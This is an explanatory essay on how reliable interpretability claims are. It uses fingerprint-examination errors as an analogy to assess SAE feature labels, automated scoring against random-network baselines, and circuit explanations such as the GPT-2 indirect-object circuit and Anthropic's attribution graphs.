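Researchers often start with a concept and search thousands of features for one that fits, rather than starting with a feature and looking for its meaning. The FBI similarly searched millions of fingerprints for one like the Madrid print. A larger search should turn up more lookalikes.

Zhang and colleagues searched for features related to the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. For each trait, a language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Each pair described how two people reacted to the same situation, one high in the trait and the other low in it. A feature became a candidate if it was active on at least 20% of either the high-trait or the low-trait sentences, and if the number of sentences it was active on differed by more than 80 between the two sets.

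Sampling luck alone would rarely produce such a gap. For an unrelated feature that is active on half of all the sentences, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 16:

√(500 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2) ≈ 15.8

A gap of 80 is about five times as large. If all the sentences were independent, chance would produce a gap that size less than once in a million features. Many sentences described similar situations, so they were not fully independent, but the threshold was still strict.

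However, the test could not exclude features that respond to another difference between the high-trait and low-trait sentences, such as a cheerful tone. It also could not show that the model uses the feature when it writes. One candidate feature for conscientiousness was active on 88% of the high-trait sentences and only 10% of the low-trait ones, but the model's answers hardly changed when the researchers raised or lowered the feature's activation.

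Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted every candidate in this way, and judges decided whether the model's answers came to show the trait more or less strongly. The researchers compared a language model's verdicts with those of the three psychologists, who judged separately and then discussed their disagreements.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language model accepted | 103 | 183 |
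| Language model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The psychologists rejected 585 of the 723 candidates (81%), so by their standard most of what the search found were lookalikes. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the language model accepted about three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected 64% of the features that the model accepted. These counts give a κ of only about 0.31 between the model and the panel, compared with 0.74 among the psychologists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains essential, and in their final procedure a psychologist checks every verdict.

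Even an accepted feature can be hard to label. The feature that Zhang and colleagues chose to represent conscientiousness activates most strongly mostly on full stops. A reader who looked only at those tokens would wrongly call it a punctuation feature. Low-trait sentences also end in full stops, but when the researchers reworded all the sentences, the feature was active on 349 high-trait sentences and only 20 low-trait ones. Raising its activation also slightly increased the model's conscientiousness score on a personality test, and lowering it had the opposite effect. "Conscientiousness" fits this evidence better than "punctuation" does, but a narrower label, such as "careful planning", might also fit.

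Examining the alternatives is a good guard against lookalikes, but the FBI's examiner stopped at the fourth of 20 candidates. Kim and colleagues built this step into their procedure by showing experts pairs of similar features side by side. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another was active only on "state". Each seemed well described when viewed alone. Comparing them suggested that the first feature covers words beginning with "sta" except "state", an exception that a reader could not find from that feature's activating examples alone.

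Such faults were rare in the experts' results, affecting between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features after the software had extended the experts' answers. But the experts compared only features with fairly similar directions, so the count does not include arbitrary boundaries between less similar ones.

### Reading the label first

Researchers judging feature labels are also at risk of reasoning backward, as in the Mayfield case, where an examiner found details in a blurred print after seeing them in a clear one. This is because the examples they look at are often ambiguous and commonly shown next to a suggested label.

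In Kim and colleagues' study, one of the three experts read the suggested labels before the examples and later reversed three judgements. One of these labels was the word "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. The expert later accepted it after noticing that phrases such as "citation omitted" did express the idea. The other two experts read the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such reversals from them.

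The word "missing" led the expert to overlook real agreement, which is the opposite of the fingerprint error, where Mayfield's print led the examiner to see agreement that was not there. When another expert could find no pattern in a feature's examples, the suggested label was "careful examination of records". The expert checked the examples again, found several that did not fit the label and rejected it. So the study offers no clear case of an expert accepting a wrong label because someone had suggested it. Similarly, in the experiments on fingerprint examiners, misleading stories changed some decisions but produced no false matches.

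The numbers are too small for either result to be reassuring. Kim and colleagues did not assign the reading order at random, so the one expert who read labels first may have differed from the rest in other ways. An expert who read a wrong label into the examples might never have noticed, and then no reversal would have appeared in the data.

Kim and colleagues recommend that people form their own idea from the examples before they see a suggestion. ACE-V sets the same order for fingerprint examiners. One of Kim and colleagues' experts also wanted to type in new sentences to see whether the feature would activate.

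## Do automated scores supply the missing error rate?

A person who labels a feature after reading examples has not tested the label on other text. Automated interpretability scoring tests labels on new text, and researchers can run it on thousands of features. One language model writes a label from a feature's activating examples, and a second model, the judge, uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on new texts. Researchers can check each prediction by running the original model on those texts and recording the feature's activation. Because the right answers are known, the score resembles a black-box study of fingerprint examiners more closely than most human tests of labels do.

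### From examples to a score

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training better SAEs, prints the instructions both models received for one feature of Gemma 2. The labelling model received 15 activating texts, strongest first, with the activating words marked. The texts mentioned a round bowl, circular craters on the Moon and a round mosquito bite. Asked to describe the feature in 30 words or fewer, the model wrote that it fires on words for round or circular shapes, including "round", "circular", "rounded" and "cylindrical".

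The judge received this label with 15 new texts in random order and had to list the ones that should activate the feature. Five of the texts used "round" or "circular" for a shape or pattern, such as a watch with a circular bezel. One mentioned the "eleventh round" of a competition. The other nine were about unrelated things, such as Facebook and financial trading.

Suppose the judge lists the five texts about shapes, but the feature is also active on "eleventh round". Then

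score = correct predictions / all predictions = 14 / 15 ≈ 93%

The one mistake is a false negative, so the false negative rate is 1 in 6 and the false positive rate is 0 in 9. The overall score of 93% does not show this difference. A judge that listed no texts would still have scored 9 out of 15, or 60%.

Fuzzing and simulation are other ways to score a label. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with certain words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places, so the label has to pick out the right word as well as the right text. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation gives more detail but takes much more compute.

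### What the score improves, and what it misses

A label that only sounds convincing can fail this test, because the judge has to apply it to new texts, including some on which the feature is inactive. The test can also cover far more features than people could judge. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 features in each of 90 SAEs, while the medical experts in Bouchacourt and Brison's study judged 30 features in all. Other researchers can repeat a test with the same instructions or a different judge. When Jin and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-5-mini, with the larger GPT-5, the average score of each type of SAE changed by less than 0.01.

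The main weakness is the choice of inactive texts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested each label on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. Random texts are rarely close to the label. If one text in 1,000 is about transport delays, a set of 50 random texts has only about a 5% chance of including one, so the test would usually miss that the invented "transport delays" feature is inactive on a headline about late trains. Using random texts is like testing fingerprint examiners on randomly chosen nonmated pairs, whereas the FBI deliberately looked for confusing ones. The features that Tian and colleagues examined all had automated scores of at least 0.9, yet some were inactive on most new texts that resembled their examples.

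Fifty inactive texts are also too few. Even if the judge makes no false positives on them, its true false positive rate could be as high as 6%. As in the calculation for the medical experts, such a rate would make most of the judge's yes answers wrong on ordinary text, where most features are inactive. An automated score does measure accuracy, but on an easy and artificially balanced set of texts.

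### When human and model judges agree

Jin and colleagues also checked whether their judge, GPT-5-mini, could replace a person. Three people recruited on a university campus did both parts of the task for 30 features. They read the activating examples, wrote their own descriptions and made predictions for 15 new texts per feature, or 450 predictions each. They disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 10, 15 and 11 of their predictions, an average agreement of 97.3%.

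Guessing cannot explain this agreement. If each judge said yes to a third of the texts, they would agree on about 56% by chance, so κ, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, would be about 0.94. But many of the texts may have been easy to judge. In the printed example, nine of the 15 texts had nothing to do with round shapes, and anyone with a reasonable description would reject them. The study does not report how often people and the model agreed on near misses.

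People and the model agreed less on which features were well explained. The correlation between each annotator's feature scores and the model's averaged 0.74, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators. With 15 texts per feature, one different answer changes a feature's score by nearly 7 percentage points, which is more than the gap of about 5 points between the best and worst types of SAE in the same paper.

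The 97.3% figure shows that a model can do this reading task much as a person would, but only the recorded activations can show whether either of them is right. The people and the model also worked from the same 15 examples, so the comparison was no more an independent check than the second opinions in the Mayfield case.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A label that predicts activations perfectly may still reveal nothing about what the model learned. Researchers can check by running the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing from text, so any learned concept researchers find in it is a false positive, like a match an examiner declares on a nonmated pair.

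Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

| Version | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Trained | They left the model unchanged |
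| Fully randomised | They replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights |
| Randomised except for embeddings | They did the same but kept the lists of numbers that stand for each token as it enters and leaves the model |
| Untrained | They used the model's saved starting weights, from before any training |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared |

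Labels for 100 sampled features from each SAE were scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Fuzzing could therefore detect a complete lack of regularity but could not distinguish a trained network from a randomised one.

The features themselves were different. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, devices for practising a task or running shoes. Another responded to "papers" in texts about sandpaper, essays and vehicle documents. A label such as "the word 'papers'" would predict this feature's activity very well, but the word was already in the input and the network had not learned what it means.

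Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, then

entropy = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …)

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and high scores, so a single label could predict their responses even though they responded to many different words. In the randomised models, features that responded to a wider range of words usually had worse scores, a difference that the average score did not show.

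The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues also found in 2023 that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found anything extra in trained models.

### Structure that passes through random weights

A defender of SAEs can reply that even a random network can preserve structure from the text it processes. Language has a great deal of structure before any network processes it, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences.

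Suppose the activations at one token are a combination of a few directions:

x = z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + …

Here z_1 might be nonzero only when the token is "papers", and most of the other z values are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = z_1 (W D_1) + z_2 (W D_2) + …

The multiplication changes the directions but not the z values, so an SAE trained on the output can still find a feature that is active only on "papers". Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that the structure also seemed to survive a random network that sets negative values to zero. Such a network may even make its input sparser. They did not settle how much each effect contributes to their main result.

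This reply defends the labels well. "The word 'papers'" correctly describes the feature in the random network, and the SAE has found something real. But the reply does not justify inferring from a high score that the model has learned a concept. For that claim, the feature from the random network is a false positive.

A high score is also a poor guide to how useful a feature is for changing what the model writes. Wang and colleagues compared the average interpretability of their 90 SAEs with how well researchers could steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at the features with the greatest effect on the model's next word.

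### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues made three baselines by leaving the language model intact and randomising part of the SAE, either the weights that determine when each feature is active or the directions that rebuild the activations. A "frozen decoder" has random directions that never change. A "soft-frozen decoder" starts with random directions that training can adjust, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 would mean no change). A "frozen encoder" has random weights that never change, so training can adjust only the directions and the level at which each feature switches on.

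They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several tests. For interpretability, a judge made predictions from labels as described above. For probing, they picked the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified texts. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying its people speak French.

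The baselines came close to the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did this well on all three. The table gives the other results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
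|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Across the two language models and three layers studied, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Nearly match" is therefore a fair description of the best baselines but not of all of them. Some tests also distinguish poorly between good and bad SAEs. On a later layer of Gemma 2, for example, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 for causal editing.

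The interpretability result is weaker evidence than it looks. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the feature's encoder weights, and these were trained in both decoder baselines. Their high scores show that good labels do not require learned directions, but not that random features are easy to label. The frozen encoder is a better test of that, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many for features with random weights.

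The soft-frozen directions were also less random than their name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 1 in 10^315. No feature could therefore point exactly at the concept, but it could move much closer to it. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost every concept is nearly at right angles to a given starting direction. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that direction. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces this maximum to about 0.31, but causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. The scores therefore do seem to depend little on finding the right directions.

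Chance could also explain the probing result. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and the researchers chose the best one for each concept. In a set that large, some features will track a concept by luck, just as a search of millions of fingerprints can produce a lookalike.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from features they had created, so they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features so that about 20 were active at a time, with some much more common than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Features in real models may be less independent than in this test, but nobody knows the true features of those models. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against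 SAEs".

### A benchmark that separates trained from untrained

Some measures do pass this kind of test. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for models that process images. They used photographs that people had annotated, such as pictures of birds with notes on the colour and pattern of each part. For each annotated concept, they looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity best matched the annotations.

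A match could still arise because two things often appear together, such as a kind of bird and its usual background. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, for instance by turning a plain breast into a spotted one. They then calculated

alignment = average change for the added concept − average change for the removed concept

In an invented example, the features for "spotted" switch on in 30% of pairs and never switch off, while those for "plain" switch off in 20% and never switch on. The alignment is then 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50.

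Trained SAEs did clearly better than an untrained one on both measures, and the untrained SAE's alignment was close to zero. Other measures did not reliably separate trained SAEs from the untrained one. One measures how similar a feature's most strongly activating images are to each other, which is close to what a person does when judging a feature by eye. It barely changed when an untrained SAE replaced a trained one. Another, which measures how well the SAE preserves which images are near each other, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

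The successful measures probably work because people chose the concepts before anyone looked at the features, so a feature has to match a label that wasn't written for it. In automated scoring, a model writes the label to fit the feature, so any feature with a regular pattern can score well, even if that pattern is just a single word. The disadvantage of fixed concepts is that a feature for something nobody annotated gets no credit.

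Klotz and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Heap and colleagues. Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE attached to a trained image model as their null model, while Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random language models. Klotz and colleagues also did not test scores based on a language model's judgement. An SAE trained on a random network might still score highly on their measures if that network preserved enough of the image.

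### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results with methods that were standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers deliberately left out a correction for the number of places they tested. If a scan covers 10,000 places and each has a 5% chance of seeming to respond by luck, about 500 will.

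*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a harder version of the same problem. Correcting for the number of tests removes results due to luck, but Heap and colleagues' random networks produced features that were really there. Comparing a result with chance is not enough, so the paper proposes comparing it with the results of the same analysis on randomised networks.

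A researcher first chooses a measure of success, T, such as the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations). The researcher calculates T for the real network, and then for B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

The real network counts as one of the B + 1 networks. If it were no different from the others, each would be equally likely to rank first. With 20 randomised networks, the chance that the real one ranks first by luck is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one randomised network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

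The paper applies this test to BERT, the older Google model. Probes on every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies, although the later layers came closer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain this information, since a word's identity is often enough to reveal its part of speech. In the third test, probes on a small Pythia model predicted where places are on a map. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model did add something by its final layers.

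The choice of null model determines what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything to them. A partly trained copy of the model could show when in training a result first appears.

Repeating the training on 20 randomised networks is manageable for probes, which are quick to train, but SAEs take longer. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each SAE, so 20 randomised networks would take about ten days of processor time. The larger difficulty is that researchers want to make claims about many individual features. If a researcher tested 1,000 features against 20 randomised networks each, about 48 could pass by luck alone, which is the same problem as with the salmon. The simplest correction divides the threshold by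 the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. A p-value that low would require 19,999 randomised networks.

The paper calls this test a low bar and treats identifiability, or whether the evidence can single out one explanation, as the deeper problem. A result that passes shows that training made a difference, but the description of that difference can still be wrong. For example, the invented "transport delays" feature has the wrong label but would probably pass, because a random network is unlikely to contain a feature that responds to people being fed up with waiting.

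## Are circuit explanations better supported than feature labels?

A feature's label can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the feature. Circuit researchers usually measure an effect before they name anything. They choose a task, interfere with parts of the model, and keep the parts that affect its performance. But the finished explanation also gives each part a role and describes how the parts work together, and researchers go back to reading examples to write this.

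### How researchers found and named a circuit

In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one left.

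The researchers looked for this procedure in the model's 144 attention heads. At each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. The researchers measured success by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56.

To find which attention heads mattered, the researchers ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change affect the final prediction only directly, not through other heads. Replacing the output of any of three late heads greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name.

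These heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. The researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them "name movers". To test the guess, they simulated each head attending fully to one name at a time and checked whether that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. This result supports the name because the test could have shown the guess to be wrong.

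Working backward, the researchers found four heads that affect where the name movers attend. Altering these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers called them "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject). Earlier heads seemed to detect that a name had been repeated. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Name | What the researchers measured | What the name adds |
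|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Replacing its output hurts the right answer, and it copies nearly any name | Copying names is its job in this task |
| S-inhibition head | Replacing its output draws the name movers towards the first "John" | It steers them away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token head | It affects the S-inhibition heads and attends from a repeated token to the earlier copy | It detects repetition and passes on the position |
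| Backup name mover | It favours the right name once the name movers are off | It stands in for them |

There is much less evidence for some of these names than for "name mover". Wang and colleagues write that they skipped further checks on the duplicate-token heads for lack of time. They also skipped checks on the circuit's induction heads, which earlier research named for continuing repeated sequences. In this circuit, the induction heads seem to pass a word's position to other heads, but the researchers did not investigate how.

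The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they switched off all three name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They grouped the eight most influential of these under one name. But while the name movers were still on, only four of the eight had behaved much like the name movers. Two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

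### Naming features in attribution graphs

Anthropic's more recent method works with features instead of whole heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of features to imitate the model's MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately. For a single prompt, they build an attribution graph by calculating how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With the default settings, they can trim about 90% of the graph's nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

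People then label the features and sort them into groups called supernodes. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym "DAG" for a name that included the word "Digital". Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the first letter mattered here. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, the researchers' "Michael Jordan" group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Such choices can be sensible, but they depend on what the researcher already thinks the model is doing.

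Ameisen and colleagues write that they "rely heavily on subjective evaluation" of what features mean, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups of features make sense. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It presents only successful cases, in diagrams it calls "subjectively determined simplifications". The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend where they do. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier text but not why the heads attended there.

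The researchers had a rare chance to check their labels for arithmetic features against a complete record, because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes in labels they had written from text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, because such sums came right after it was active in the examples. It actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less accurate in areas that are less clear-cut than arithmetic, such as the many kinds of refusal.

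*ADAG* (2026), which proposes an automatic method for grouping features into supernodes, points out that earlier grouping was entirely manual and that it was unclear what properties a good supernode should have. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say that grouping by hand takes one to two hours per graph. They compared groups made by people with groups made by a language model on 15 graphs. A judge model read a description of a group and had to pick the only one of ten features that belonged to it.

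| Who made the groups | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People | 66.6% |
| A language model, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% |
| Nobody (random groups) | 22.1% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the human groups are clearly not arbitrary. But the test shows only that the features in each group have something describable in common, not that the model uses the group as a unit. People may have scored lower partly because they grouped features by their role in one prompt, as with "Digital", and a general description can miss that role.

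### Testing the names by intervention

Lindsey and colleagues tested their labels by changing the model, and finalized the labels and groups before measuring the results. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph suggested that it first works out "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group and switched on a "California" group taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

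The swap is much stronger evidence than showing that suppressing "Texas" disrupts the answer, because the researchers could use the label to predict a specific new answer. The label could still be wrong, since the swap would have had the same result if the two groups had stood for "Austin" and "Sacramento" instead of the states. The choice of name therefore still depends partly on the examples the researchers read.

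Another test gave less consistent results. For 36 + 59, suppressing the group for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to overinterpret such patterns.

They also call their validation very coarse. They usually change several features at once and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. They typically try the change at several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass. Across many pairs of features, the graphs' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation, but predictions of a change's effects became much worse further along in the model.

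### Four tests of a circuit

A circuit can pass one test and fail another, so it matters which one a claim rests on. Sufficiency is whether the circuit can do the task on its own. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give the usual score:

share recovered = (circuit − altered) / (full model − altered)

Each term measures performance, and "altered" is the full model's performance on an input altered to remove the clue it needs. If the full model scores 80 on the original input and 20 on the altered one, and the circuit scores 65, the share recovered is 45/60, or 75%. The share becomes unreliable when the full model's two scores are close. On one marketing question, Wu and Barez measured −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the altered input and 0.10 for a circuit, so the share recovered was more than 200%.

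The result also depends on how much of the model the researcher leaves running. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only a circuit's chosen connections with keeping every outgoing connection from the same components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Necessity is whether removing the circuit harms the task. Some harm is likely after any large removal, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also remove a random set of parts of the same size and type:

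necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without circuit) / accuracy of full model

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% without the random parts and to 20% without the circuit, necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5.

Li and Subramani argue for two further tests. Consistency is whether the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next. They measure it as the average share of each example's own circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. Specificity is whether the circuit matters more for its own task than other tasks' circuits do:

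specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing other tasks' circuits

The GPT-2 circuit keeps 87% of the full model's preference for the right name in a simple sufficiency test. But Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and some others came even closer to the full model, so a good score does not show that the list of parts is complete. When they searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps as large as 87% of the original preference.

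In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. They asked whether each circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it removes all information about the task, and whether it has any unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the GPT-2 circuit for names, passed none. Shi and colleagues stress that even these are far better than random sets of connections.

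### When another task's circuit matters as much

Li and Subramani tested necessity, consistency and specificity on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic, school science questions and the task with Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how important each part of the model was and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of its examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and separately for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, using two methods of estimating importance.

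| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, first method | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, second method | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Most component-level circuits were necessary for their tasks and, judged by median figures, very consistent. But removing one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Similarly, a loop or whorl in a fingerprint is a real feature, but too many people share it for it to identify anyone.

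Neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example, so an explanation based on them would leave out nearly everything the model used. In a smaller test on one model, circuits made of SAE features were also specific, but only slightly more consistent than those made of neurons.

Some tasks were exceptions to these averages. Removing the components that belonged only to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on other tasks. Removing the neuron-level circuit for the Mary and John task did not affect the model's performance on that task. This may be because the neurons all came from MLP blocks, while the circuit Wang and colleagues described consists of attention heads.

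The low specificity of whole components does not directly refute the GPT-2 circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, the first method produced circuits that were over 90% MLP blocks, and switching off whole blocks is a crude change, whereas Wang and colleagues altered particular heads at particular words in GPT-2. Li and Subramani also suggest that models may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks. A shared part could then have a real role in each task, but its effect on addition would be a poor reason to call it an addition component.

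The choice of method even affects which parts count as important. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. The component-level circuits that the two methods found for the same task scored 0.23 on average, while the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

### The head that usually looked elsewhere

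Researchers have rarely re-examined the published roles of circuit components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to work out the roles of components in circuits that people had already explained. One component was head 2.6 of the small model Pythia-160M, which Tigges and colleagues had called a "previous-token head" in 2024, in a circuit for the same task with names. The agent did not consistently find this behavior, so the researchers checked the head on 150 samples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

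Whether the label is wrong depends on what it means. If "previous-token head" means a head that usually attends to the previous token, the label is wrong, because the true figure is unlikely to be much above 50% even allowing for sampling error. But 42% is far above chance, since a head with no preference among 50 tokens would pick the previous one 2% of the time. Someone could reasonably use the label for a head that favours the previous token over any other position.

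The label could also describe only what the head does in one task. In the GPT-2 circuit, previous-token heads matter because they copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. A head could do this reliably in that task and still behave differently in a news article. The agent's results count somewhat against this defence of the label, because the agent started from sentences in the original task, though it also wrote its own.

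Other heads fit the name "previous-token head" under any definition. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads that always attend exactly one position back. A reader who sees the same name in two papers cannot tell which kind of head it refers to unless the researchers state how often the pattern holds and on what text. Fingerprint examiners had a similar problem when they used the word "identification" but applied different, unstated thresholds.

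Haklay and colleagues also doubted the published role of several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but they found support for the way experts group heads. They measured how far apart two heads are by exchanging their weights, which should barely change the model's output if the heads do the same job. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to others. In five circuits, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts' groupings are better than chance, but the groups are not sharply separated. The scores depend only on which heads are grouped together, so they would be the same if every group had the wrong name.

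The agent often agreed with the published roles, but this is weaker support than it seems because Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the heads of the GPT-2 circuit and their roles from memory. Like the examiners who verified the Mayfield match, the agent could have had the earlier answer before it began its analysis.

### How far intervention answers the objection

Most circuit explanations rest on experiments in which researchers intervene on a model's components. When these experiments show that a component matters, the criticism of fingerprinting does not apply to that claim, because anyone can repeat the intervention and get a number that does not depend on whether the component's examples look alike. A feature label based on reading examples has no such support. Some recent circuit methods skip the experiments. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language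 Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, infers connections from recorded activations alone.

Removing a component is weaker evidence for its name than for its effect, because many names can fit the same effect. If removing a head makes "Mary" less likely, the head might copy names, or it might favour women's names after a sentence about a man. Both descriptions predict the same drop. To choose between them, a researcher needs a case where their predictions differ, such as a sentence about two women.

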